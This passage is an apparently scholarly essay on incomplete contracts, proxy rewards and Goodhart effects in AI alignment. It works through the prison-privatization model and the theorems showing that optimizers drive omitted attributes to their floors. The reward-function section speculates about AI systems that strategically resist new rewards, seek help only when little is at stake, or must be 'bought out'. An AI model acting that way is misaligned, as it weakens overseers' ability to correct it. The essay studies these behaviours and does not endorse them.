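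Even if Maskin and Tirole are right, their solution works only if both parties eventually learn the true pay-offs. Designers who have not noticed that their recommender system is damaging a community cannot announce that damage or challenge a report that omits it.

### A contractor who can cut quality without breaking the contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies the theory to whether a government should run a service, such as a prison, itself or hire a contractor. A contract can specify some of the service but not all of its quality.

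A manager provides the basic service at a price P₀. The service is worth B₀ to society and costs the manager C₀. The manager can also put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). Effort i goes into improving quality, which raises it by β(i) after subtracting the cost of the improvement. Neither change breaks the contract, and both sides can see the changes, but a court can't verify them.

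A private contractor controls the prison and can cut costs without asking anyone. To be paid for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and they split β(i) equally. The pay-offs are:

government: B₀ − P₀ + ½β(i) − b(e)

contractor: P₀ − C₀ + ½β(i) + c(e) − e − i

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government could replace the manager and still keep a fraction 1 − λ of the gains, so the two negotiate only over the remaining fraction λ. The manager's pay-off is P₀ − C₀ + (λ/2)(c(e) − b(e) + β(i)) − e − i, and the government receives the rest of the surplus. When λ is low, the manager is easy to replace and has little reason to come up with ideas.

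A unit of effort costs 1, so each manager works until the last unit brings them a private gain of 1:

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| First-best | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The contractor ignores b′, the damage to quality, and so cuts costs too far. The public manager takes the damage into account, because the government would not approve a cut without considering it, but does too little of everything.

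The next table uses made-up functions to show how the comparison can change when cutting costs does damage. Let c(e) = 20√e, β(i) = 16√i and λ = ½. Cutting costs does no damage in the first three rows, and each unit of cost-cutting effort does damage worth 1 in the last three. The final column gives the gain over the basic service after subtracting all effort.

| | Costs saved | Damage to quality | Quality improvement | Net gain |
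|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage: first-best | 200 | 0 | 128 | 164 |
| No damage: private | 200 | 0 | 64 | 148 |
| No damage: public | 50 | 0 | 32 | 71.75 |
| Damage: first-best | 100 | 25 | 128 | 114 |
| Damage: private | 200 | 100 | 64 | 48 |
| Damage: public | 40 | 4 | 32 | 60 |

The private contractor saves 200 in both cases, because the damage doesn't affect the contractor's choices. Without damage, the contractor is cheaper and better than the public manager. With damage, the contractor is still cheaper, but quality ends up 36 below the basic level, while the public manager raises it by 28. The government expects this and can insist on a lower P₀ at the start, but that only moves money between the two sides and doesn't change how much the contractor cuts.

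Hart and colleagues prove more generally that private provision is better when cost cutting does little damage, or when there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives. Public provision is better when the damage nearly cancels the savings and also either quality improvements matter little or public employees are hard to replace. Private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. These results assume that the government acts in society's interest. In an extension of the model, a politician who takes bribes privatizes too much, and one who hands out public jobs for votes may privatize too little.

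By these tests, a city should hire a private company to collect its garbage, since a careless crew does little harm. Weapons procurement also suits private firms, because governments can write performance requirements into the contract and innovation is valuable. Prisons are harder, as the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult institutions illustrate. Most of them required a prison to have written rules on a subject but did not specify the rules. A private operator in Elizabeth, New Jersey, had a contract that specified the types of workers to hire, but it still hired guards whose experience was in guarding warehouses. When a riot broke out there in June 1995, the guards fled and called the police from a pay phone. Gaps in the contract were only part of the problem, since the operator also broke explicit terms on training and the immigration service failed to enforce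 them.

A state evaluation in Tennessee counted 214 injuries in a private prison over 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 in two public prisons. The prisons may have reported injuries differently, and Hart and colleagues admit that no systematic evidence existed. They conclude only that the theoretical case against private prisons is plausible, and that it is strongest for maximum-security prisons, where the permissible use of force matters most and is hardest to define.

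### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reasons for gaps in contracts and in reward functions. People who draft contracts and people who design reward functions both overlook circumstances, and both drafting and engineering are costly. A contract can't include something a court can't verify, and a reward function can't include something that no known technique can teach a system. Designers may also release a system with a reward they know to be rough because they intend to revise it, just as businesses may sign an incomplete contract that they plan to renegotiate.

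They then apply results from economics to AI. From work on unmeasured tasks, they conclude that designers of a self-driving car may have to weaken its reward for speed if they can reward considerate driving only unreliably. From work on property rights, they take the idea that a principal can sometimes solve the problem by "selling the firm to the agent", so that the agent gains or loses from everything that happens to the business. For an AI system, this would mean rewarding it for broad results as well as its own task. For example, they suggest that designers might also reward a system that tags photographs on a social network for the network's size or ad revenue, and penalize it for bad publicity. This would penalize offensive tags that drive users away, but not harm that leaves the company's results untouched, so the broader reward is still a proxy.

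Their other suggestions concern systems that might act strategically to keep their current goals. A badly aligned system loses more than a well-aligned one when a human takes over, so a system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of its alignment. They note, however, that a system could ask for help only where it has little to lose from the human's answer. They also expect that designers may have to "buy out" such a system to get it to accept a new reward, and that the first reward would determine how much they had to offer. They describe these ideas as speculative.

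"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" presents an argument from legal scholarship as its main contribution. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A person whose contract pays for each box and has no clause about vases walks around the vase. The written terms are the same, but the person's agreement also has implied terms that come from law and custom. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

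A designer can't get the same result by adding a rule against breaking things. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase. If the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care very much. People handle such cases by predicting what their community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can learn to predict this for any community and count predicted condemnation against an action. The proposal is a conjecture and a research program, and they report no experiment.

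*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often train these models by showing people pairs of responses and asking which is better. They fit a reward function, which scores responses, to these choices and then train the model to produce responses with high scores. Because the reward function is learned from a limited set of comparisons instead of written explicitly, it is least reliable in situations the comparisons did not cover. If people tended to prefer longer responses, for example, the model may learn to be wordy instead of helpful.

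Stanczak and colleagues suggest using social norms, welfare economics and law to fill the gaps. A model that better understood local norms would not recommend an evening at a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden. Developers can also use constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticize and revise its own responses according to written principles. But Stanczak and colleagues warn against taking the contract metaphor too literally, because a designer trying to complete the contract may never ask who should have had a say in it.

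*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the principal-agent model more broadly and identifies a difference between human employees and AI systems. An employer with all the relevant information can use a suitable contract to get good work from an employee with different goals. With an AI system, a wrong objective can cause trouble by itself, and full information helps only if someone uses it to change the objective.

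### Where the analogy fails

The models of ownership depend on bargaining. The chef refuses to train because someone else will take too much of the return, but an AI system does not hold back work in the hope of a larger share. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that designers and machines don't bargain over rewards as people bargain over contracts. "Selling the firm" to a machine therefore doesn't change its incentives to invest, and only means choosing a broader objective for it.

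Courts also matter less for reward functions than for contracts, because a developer can reward a system based on a private opinion that would not stand up as evidence. The problem of verification largely disappears, but someone still has to notice the attribute and turn it into a usable training signal.

The biggest difference between contracts and reward functions is that reward functions are easier to change. An employer needs a worker's consent to change a contract, while a developer can rewrite a reward function and retrain the system at any time, unless the system is able and inclined to resist. This makes many gaps easy to repair. The remaining harm is whatever happens before someone notices the gap, plus anything that retraining cannot undo. For example, a community may take years to recover from the effects of a recommender that its developer can correct in a week.

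The law cannot punish a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that outside penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context", and look instead to something like the internal sense of shame. People who would be ashamed to break a vase give it some weight even though nobody pays them to. Economists and computer scientists can represent this as a *residual weight*, the weight that an agent gives to an omitted attribute although the proxy does not reward it. A language model can learn a great deal about norms from text, but it may know that people would condemn an action and still give that fact no weight. People can sue the company that runs the system, which gives the company a reason to fix the reward. But lawsuits work only after the damage, and only for harms that someone can trace to the system.

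The prison model applies to AI systems better than the yacht example does, because its contractor does harm simply by ignoring an attribute the contract omits. Public managers take quality into account because they need approval for each change, and an operator could likewise require approval before an AI system changes how it does a job. This works in the model because the government can see the damage, so approval would protect an operator only against damage they can see.

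Cheaper effort makes the contractor's mistake worse. In the example with damage, suppose AI tools halve the cost of each unit of cost-cutting effort. The contractor now puts in 400 units instead of 100, which doubles the savings to 400 and quadruples the damage to 400. After subtracting the cost of the effort, the net gain of 48 becomes a loss of 152. Hart and colleagues rule out cases like this by assuming that further cost cutting always saves at least as much as it destroys. Without that assumption, a contractor who pays for the effort but not the damage has no reason to stop when further cuts destroy more than they save.

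## The proof that a proxy optimizer drives omitted attributes to their floor

A prison contractor stops cutting quality at some point because cutting takes effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimizer has no such effort to limit it, so it stops only when the proxy can rise no further. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had claimed only that a system like this will often push the variables it ignores to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows that this always happens in a particular class of worlds, and the proof takes a few lines.

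### The model in full

A state s of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. A state is feasible if no attribute is below its floor and C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C measures how far a state exceeds the available resources. For the recommender, C(s) is the sum of the squares of the four attributes, minus 100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the cost function C and the true utility U are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Raising one attribute while holding the others fixed therefore increases both cost and utility.

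The designers give the optimizer a proxy Ũ that depends on J of the L attributes, where J < L. In the theorems, Ũ is also continuous and strictly increasing in each of those J attributes.

The state then moves continuously from its starting point, and only the optimizer moves it. The path must stay within the feasible set and eventually bring the proxy to its supremum, the lowest number that the proxy cannot exceed in any feasible state. The supremum is the proxy's maximum if some feasible state reaches one, and it is infinite if the proxy can grow without bound.

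The model assumes nothing else about the optimizer. A permitted path can stall, reverse direction, or lower community well-being for a while without gaining anything. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement to the paper, describes two ways to analyze such an optimizer. One is to look for results that hold on every permitted path, and the other is to assume the worst path, since AI systems often behave unpredictably. The two theorems take the first approach.

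### Theorem 1

Suppose a proxy of this kind depends on fewer than L attributes and the optimization converges to a state s\*. Then every omitted attribute is at its floor in s\*.

Suppose for contradiction that the process settles at s\*, where some omitted attribute k is still above its floor. Let eₖ denote one unit of attribute k and nothing else.

1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε. The new state, s\* − εeₖ, respects the floor because attribute k had room to fall.
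2. The constraint function is strictly increasing, so C(s\* − εeₖ) < C(s\*) ≤ 0. There are now resources to spare.
3. The proxy does not depend on attribute k, so its value has not changed.
4. Choose any attribute j that the proxy does cover and raise it by a small amount δ. Because C is continuous, a small enough δ fits within the spare resources, and C(s\* − εeₖ + δeⱼ) ≤ 0.
5. The proxy is strictly increasing in attribute j, so it is now higher than it was at s\*.

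The proxy is continuous, so if the process settles at s\*, the proxy's value converges to Ũ(s\*). But another feasible state has a higher proxy value, so Ũ(s\*) is not the supremum and the process can't settle at s\*.

In the recommender, each further trade of this kind raises revenue by less. At (7, 7, 1, 1), lowering diversity from 1 to 0 raises revenue only from 7 to 7.07. But the gain stays positive while diversity is above its floor, and the proof requires only a positive gain.

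Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, later traced the effect to "incompleteness and shared resources", which are steps 3 and 2 respectively. Step 2 fails if lowering an omitted attribute frees no resources that the proxy can use, which happens when the attributes support each other. Step 3 fails if the agent gives the omitted attribute even a little weight for some other reason.

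Step 5 is easier to overlook. If the designers cap both targets, so that revenue and engagement quality above 6 earn no further reward, the proxy is no longer strictly increasing. It then reaches its maximum of 12 at both (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) and (6, 6, 0, 0). The theorem therefore no longer determines what happens to diversity and well-being, and a black-box optimizer might or might not reduce them.

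The omitted attributes can reach their floor even if the process never converges. If the recommender's budget were a plain sum, so that the four attributes could add up to at most 20, the proxy s₁ + s₂ would be at its maximum whenever revenue and quality shared all 20 units. The optimizer could then shift units back and forth between them forever. Diversity and well-being would still be at zero, because steps 1 to 5 apply to any state that maximizes the proxy.

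The theorem does not apply when no state maximizes the proxy. This can happen because a strictly increasing cost may never reach the limit. For instance, C(s) = −e^(−x) − e^(−y) rises with both attributes but stays below zero, so x and y can both grow without bound, with no tradeoff between them.

The proof never uses true utility, and Neth relies on this to extend the result to proxies that merely correlate with what people value. If a department cares only about the significance of its research but counts only papers, significance is an omitted attribute in the theorem's sense. It ends at its floor, provided significance and paper count compete for the same hours. Because the proof doesn't use true utility, Theorem 1 alone also cannot show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If people cared very little about diversity,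 for example, the best feasible state might also have almost none of it.

An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, complained that the assumptions about strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a hurried reader might think more was going on than there was. I think the complaint is fair, because the proof is nearly routine once those assumptions are granted.

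 The proof is useful mainly because it shows exactly which facts about a real system someone would have to check.

The four-attribute example sets its floors at zero because Theorem 1 assumes an increasing cost function, and the sum of squares is not increasing below zero. Suppose the floors for diversity and well-being were −3 instead. Lowering well-being from 0 to −3 would use 9 units of the budget, since (−3)² = 9, and revenue would have to fall. The optimizer would therefore stop at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with both omitted attributes 3 above their floors.

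### Theorem 2

The harm from an attribute reaching its floor depends on how low the floor is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u-costly* if every permitted path on which the proxy tends to its supremum ends with true utility at u or below. If the proxy only comes arbitrarily close to its supremum again and again, without converging to it, the definition requires less: true utility must repeatedly fall to u or below, or come arbitrarily close to u. Here u can be any number, so a large negative u represents a disaster.

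The theorem connects two statements and claims that each implies the other:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

In the second statement, the floor is chosen last. For any level of disaster, any proxy and any omitted attribute, there is a floor for that attribute low enough to produce the disaster. If the floors are already fixed, true utility can't fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. The paper's introduction states the result more loosely, saying that any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the principal "arbitrarily worse off". Neth's restatement of the theorem is weaker than the original because it requires a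 low floor for *some* omitted attribute, while in the original any omitted attribute will do.

A set of states is *compact* if it is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and bounded, meaning that it fits inside a box of finite size. The sets in this condition are always closed because C and U are continuous, so the condition only requires them to be bounded. For every utility level u, however low, the states that satisfy the constraint on C and have utility of at least u must all fit in a finite box. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain loosely that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The condition considers only the constraint on C and ignores the floors.

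Neth's world of happiness and beauty meets the condition. Its constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and true utility is x + y. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, because 2 raised to that power is about 20. A state with utility of at least u must therefore have at least u − 4.32 of each, so the acceptable states fit in a box. Neth sets both floors at zero, but they could be as low as one likes, because 2ˣ increases with x even when x is negative, unlike x². The other rows in this table show what an optimizer of happiness alone would do if the floor for beauty were lower.

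| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.248 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.320 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.322 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.322 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 reduces beauty by 100 units and raises happiness by 0.07 units. If the disaster level is u = −50, any floor below about −54.4 is low enough to reach it.

A second example from Neth fails the compactness condition. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. Moving one unit of resources from x to y always raises utility by 1, so the feasible states above any given utility level include some with arbitrarily low x, and the set of those states is unbounded. An optimizer whose proxy is y drives x to its floor, as Theorem 1 implies, and people are better off the lower that floor is. An optimizer whose proxy is x drives y to its floor, and utility falls without limit as that floor is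 lowered. When compactness fails, some proxy escapes the theorem's conclusion, but others may still cause unlimited losses.

### How the proof goes

We first prove that compactness implies disaster. Let u be a level of true utility, and let k be an attribute that a given proxy omits. We call a state acceptable if it satisfies the resource constraint, has true utility of at least u, and respects the floors of all attributes other than k. If no state is acceptable, every feasible state has true utility below u and there is nothing left to prove.

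Otherwise the acceptable states form a compact set, so the proxy, which is continuous, reaches a maximum at some acceptable state. At that state, we can repeat the trade from Theorem 1, lowering attribute k slightly and raising some attribute in the proxy, as long as the floor for k is low enough. This condition on the floor is where B comes from. The trade gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value than any acceptable state.

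The optimizer eventually brings the proxy close to its supremum, which is at least as high as the proxy's value in this new state. From some point on, the proxy therefore exceeds its value in every acceptable state. The states the optimizer reaches are still feasible, so they can be unacceptable only because their true utility is below u.

The other half starts from a set that is not compact and constructs a proxy that avoids disaster. If the acceptable states for some u don't fit in a box, there is an endless sequence of them along which some attribute k goes to plus or minus infinity. If attribute k grows, let the proxy be that attribute alone and let the path visit each state of the sequence in turn. The proxy rises without limit, and true utility is at least u at every visit. (Between visits the path passes through a state that takes the lower value of each attribute from the two neighbors,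 which is affordable because C is increasing.)

If attribute k falls instead, the proxy covers all the other attributes and is defined as −sₖ along the sequence, so it rises as attribute k falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use Tietze's extension theorem to define the proxy everywhere else.

This half of the proof has two problems. Tietze's theorem guarantees that the extended proxy is continuous but not that it is strictly increasing, which the model also requires. The path also visits states that any fixed floor would rule out. Neither problem affects the first half, which predicts harm.

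Theorem 2 does not apply to the recommender example, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the theorem to explain why optimizing any pair of the example's attributes eventually leaves true utility below where it started. The feasible states form a ball around zero, which satisfies the compactness condition, but the constraint function is not increasing below zero. An optimizer of revenue and quality ends with a true utility of 14.14 even if the floors are at −1,000. Utility falls in the example because the starting state is already fairly good.

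### Sensitivity and Proposition 1

Checking compactness directly is hard, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition that is easier to recognize. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the true utility gained by spending one more small unit of resources on attribute i. In the four-attribute example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the starting state (1, 1, 7, 7), a unit of budget spent on revenue adds utility at a rate of 1/2, and a unit spent on diversity adds 1/14. At the first-best, all four sensitivities are 1/10 and no small trade helps. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the two rates have swapped, and the optimizer is taking budget from where it is worth 1/2 and spending it where it is worth 1/14.

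Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

1. Each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero as the attribute grows without limit.
2. U and C are *additively separable*. Each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece, so the value of diversity, for example, does not depend on the level of revenue.
3. An extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount η.

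Sensitivity can fall because people value each extra unit less or because each extra unit takes more resources to produce. As an example of the first case, suppose a unit of any attribute takes one unit of resources, and attribute i contributes 1 − e^(−sᵢ) to true utility. Its sensitivity is then e^(−sᵢ), which is about 0.05 for an attribute at 3 and about 20 for an attribute at −3. An optimizer that moves resources from the second attribute to the first destroys about 400 times as much utility as it creates, and the ratio grows as it moves more.

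In general, suppose the state moves away from a feasible state along any straight line. If no attribute falls, the cost rises by at least η for every unit gained, and the state eventually becomes infeasible. Some attributes must therefore fall to free resources for the others. Far enough along the line, every rising attribute has a sensitivity below some number b, and every falling attribute has a sensitivity above a larger number a. Each unit of resources moved from the falling attributes to the rising ones then reduces true utility by at least a − b. The falling attributes release at least η of resources for each unit they fall, so the amount moved grows without limit and true utility eventually drops below any u.

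Proposition 1, at least, is only a curved version of a simpler linear model. The NeurIPS reviewer wondered whether this was true of the paper's results, but guessed that it was not quite true. Separability lets us measure each attribute by the utility it contributes instead of in its own units. True utility then becomes a plain sum, and the first condition becomes the textbook assumption that each further unit of utility from the same source uses at least as much of the budget as the last.

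The three conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. Neth's happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness but fails the third condition, because the cost of a unit of beauty shrinks toward zero as beauty falls. When beauty is at −10, lowering it by another unit frees less than a thousandth of a unit of resources. The separability condition is the most restrictive, since it rules out worlds where one attribute makes another more valuable. Because the three conditions guarantee compactness, they also rule out any true utility that has a lower limit, a restriction Neth considers implausible.

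### No speed, no path, no probability

Both theorems describe what happens in the limit. If a path meets the model's requirements, so does the same path run a thousand times more slowly, so the assumptions don't determine whether diversity will reach its floor in a week or a century. Neth notes that a result about rates would need substantive assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

How close a real optimizer gets to the limit can matter a great deal. On the even-handed path in the four-attribute example, true utility starts at 16, is 18.89 when the proxy reaches 90% of its maximum, and is back to 16 at 99%. In the world of happiness and beauty, if the floor for beauty is −100 and the optimizer wastes nothing, stopping once happiness is within one part in ten thousand of its maximum would leave beauty at about −7. Almost all of the damage in that example comes from pursuing gains too small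 for anyone to notice, and the model assumes that the optimizer pursues them.

The theorems also do not determine the path that true utility takes, so it may rise before it falls or fall from the start. A designer therefore can't conclude from them that an early improvement is a good sign or a bad one.

The model also contains no uncertainty. Neth suggests that one way to add it is to let each sᵢ stand for the *expected* value of attribute i. All the results still hold, but true utility then depends only on the separate averages, so it cannot represent a dislike of outcomes in which several things go wrong together.

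Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, model an optimizer that starts with a probability distribution over states of the world and changes it according to its optimizing power, k. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states where the target is close to its supremum. One example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × target), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

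Suppose a recommender starts out equally likely to end in the first-best state, where the proxy is 10, or in (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where it is 14.14. With a Boltzmann optimizer at k = 1, the odds in favor of the second state are about 63 to 1, and at k = 2 they are nearly 4,000 to 1. The counterpart of Theorem 1 in this setting is that, if the feasible set is compact, the probability that an omitted attribute is more than any given distance above its floor tends to zero as k grows. But k does not measure time, money or computing power, so this version does not establish how fast omitted attributes fall either.

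The proof does not show how likely designers are to choose a harmful proxy. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist even among those that pass demanding tests, but they stress that they prove only existence. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which they leave as an open problem.

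## When reaching the floor makes things worse overall

Theorem 1 leaves open whether people are worse off once the omitted attributes reach their floors. Neth, whose paper is forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, sets out the missing step as a short argument:

1. Maximizing a proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor.
2. It is bad for every omitted attribute to be at its floor.
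3. Therefore, maximizing a proxy is bad.

Theorem 1 supports the first premise. The second needs separate support, and its meaning depends on whether the final state is compared with the best feasible state, the state people started in, or the state immediately before the final one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the last comparison. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper distinguishes a weak regime, where optimizing the proxy further is useless, from a strong one, where it lowers the expected value of the true goal.

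### One final state, two starting points

Neth's model has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), where 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The proxy measures only happiness. The table shows the highest possible happiness at each level of beauty.

| Beauty | Highest happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Suppose people start at (3, 3), where true utility is 6. That state uses 16 units of resources, so an optimizer that wastes nothing first uses the spare resources to raise happiness to 3.58, and everyone gains. It then takes resources from beauty, row by row, until true utility falls to 4.25.

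If people start at (2, 2) instead, true utility is 4. The same optimizer raises happiness to 4 without changing beauty, which brings true utility to 6. True utility then falls through the same rows to 4.25. People end up 0.25 better off than they started, 1.75 worse off than at the peak, and 2.40 short of the first-best. If people start with equal amounts of both attributes, the optimizer leaves them worse off overall when they start with more than about 2.12 of each.

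*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other patterns that can occur when a system picks outputs by a proxy score, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy does not by itself guarantee any of them. For example, a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every output correctly, so maximizing it does no harm.

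The four-attribute example can produce two of these patterns with the same proxy, revenue plus engagement quality. If optimization starts at the first-best, (5, 5, 5, 5), true utility can only decline. If it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), the optimizer could remove all diversity and well-being before using the freed budget to raise revenue and engagement quality, so true utility would fall from 16 to 2 and then rise to 14.14.

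### Two objections to compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 guarantees disaster if the compactness condition holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak to guarantee harm because it doesn't restrict where the floors are. The world of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness, yet people who start at (2, 2) gain, because beauty can't fall below zero. If the floor for beauty were about −0.26, the optimizer would end at a true utility of 4, the same as at the start, and any lower floor would leave people worse off. Predicting whether a real proxy will do harm therefore requires finding out what the floors are.

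Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true utility that is bounded below. Suppose utility can never fall below −10. Every feasible state then has a utility of at least −10, so compactness would require all feasible states to fit in a finite box. They don't, because the condition ignores floors and lowering an attribute of a feasible state always leaves it feasible.

Optimizing a proxy can still harm people whose utility has a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), an S-shaped function whose values lie between 0 and 1. It ranks all states in the same order as x + y, so the first-best is still (3.32, 3.32), and an optimizer of happiness still ends with no beauty. Starting from (3, 3), this lowers true utility from 0.998 to 0.986. The S-shaped function violates compactness, which the plain sum satisfies, even though both lead to the same choice between any two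 states.

He adds that unbounded utility causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. For example, if a gamble's possible losses double each time their probability halves, its expected loss is infinite.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a partial answer. Under their Theorem 2, utility can fall below any given level, which is impossible if utility has a lowest value. The objection therefore applies mainly to their definition of disaster, which other researchers have replaced with definitions that suit bounded utility. Cross and colleagues call an objective η-catastrophic if optimizing it without limit always brings expected human value to η or below, where η lies between the worst and best values available. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep rewards between −1 and 1 and call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set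 no higher than the value people had before they deployed the AI system.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that use the actual floors. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. A proxy optimizer ends with all omitted attributes at their floors, so under this condition its final state never maximizes true utility.

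*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. The optimizer ends in one of those states, so people end up worse off than if nothing had been optimized. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state and so can't have that attribute at its floor.

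In the world of happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance always holds because the best achievable state includes 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance depends on where people start, because the best state without beauty has a utility of 4.25, which is lower than the utility of (3, 3) but higher than that of (2, 2).

Neither Minimal Balance nor Actual Balance implies compactness or follows from it. The S-shaped utility violates compactness but satisfies Minimal Balance, and also Actual Balance if people start at (3, 3). For the opposite case, Neth changes the constraint to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility to x + 2y, and keeps the floors at zero. Compactness holds, but x now uses up more of the limit than the same amount of y and counts for only half as much, so the best feasible state has x = 0. Optimizing y alone leads to that same state, so omitting x from the proxy does no harm.

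This result also depends on where the floor is. If x could fall to −1, the best state would have x at about −0.26, but the optimizer would push x to −1, giving a true utility of 7 instead of 7.21.

The conditions also differ in how precisely people must be able to measure value:

| Condition | What has to be settled about true utility |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Everything except the zero point and the size of the unit, as with a temperature scale |
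| Actual Balance | Only the order of states from worse to better |
| Minimal Balance | Only which feasible states are best |

Neth considers the balance conditions' weaker requirements an advantage. Someone can accept Actual Balance while doubting that anyone could say *how much* better one state is than another, and even while leaving some pairs of states unranked. This advantage matters more because the model contains no uncertainty. When people choose among outcomes that are certain, only the order of the outcomes affects their choices, so it is odd for a condition to depend on anything more.

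As Neth words it, Actual Balance is stricter than his argument needs. In the four-attribute example, suppose the starting state is (1, 1, 7, 7), where true utility is 16, and the proxy is again revenue plus engagement quality. The state with no community well-being and 5.77 of everything else is feasible and worth 17.32, so losing well-being alone need not make things worse. The same is true of diversity, so Actual Balance fails. The optimizer still ends at 14.14, because it removes both. Neth's argument only needs every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors to be worse than the start. His proof that Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance uses this weaker wording.

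### How much the proxy costs

Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the first-best minus the true utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility of that final state, so it is negative when maximizing the proxy improves on the starting state. In the four-attribute example that starts from (1, 1, 7, 7), the ideal loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 and the actual loss is 16 − 14.14 = 1.86.

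| Attributes in the proxy | Final true utility | Ideal loss | Actual loss from (1, 1, 7, 7) | Actual loss from (1, 1, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 1.86 | −2.14 |
| 3 | 17.32 | 2.68 | −1.32 | −5.32 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | −4 | −8 |

Neth's rule is to find and maximize true utility when doing so uses up no more utility than the ideal loss, which is 5.86 for a proxy with two attributes. This rule compares the complete objective only with the proxy, but designers can often choose to do nothing instead. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), doing nothing gives a utility of 16, which is more than the proxy gives, so a complete objective adds only 4 to the best alternative. The limit is still 5.86 when starting from (1, 1, 5, 5), because the proxy does better than doing nothing there.

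If several states maximize the proxy, the loss depends on which one the optimizer reaches, and Neth suggests judging the proxy by the worst of them. For example, if the designers cap the rewards for revenue and engagement quality at 6 each, the ideal loss is 0.52 when the optimizer leaves diversity and well-being at 3.74, but 8 when it reduces them to zero.

Finding the size of a loss requires more measurement than finding its sign. Starting from (3, 3) in the world of happiness and beauty, the actual loss is 1.75 with the plain sum and 0.012 with the S-shaped function. Actual Balance guarantees that both losses are positive, but comparing the loss with the resources needed for a better objective requires knowing which scale is right.

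### Do the balance conditions assume the conclusion?

Minimal Balance is easy to accept because it is a weak assumption. Suppose community well-being counts for only a hundredth as much as each of the other attributes, and the proxy includes everything else. The best state still contains a little well-being, because the first small amount uses almost none of the budget. Minimal Balance therefore holds, but the ideal loss is about 0.0003. Failing to reach the best state is a minor objection to the proxy, since no real process reaches that state either.

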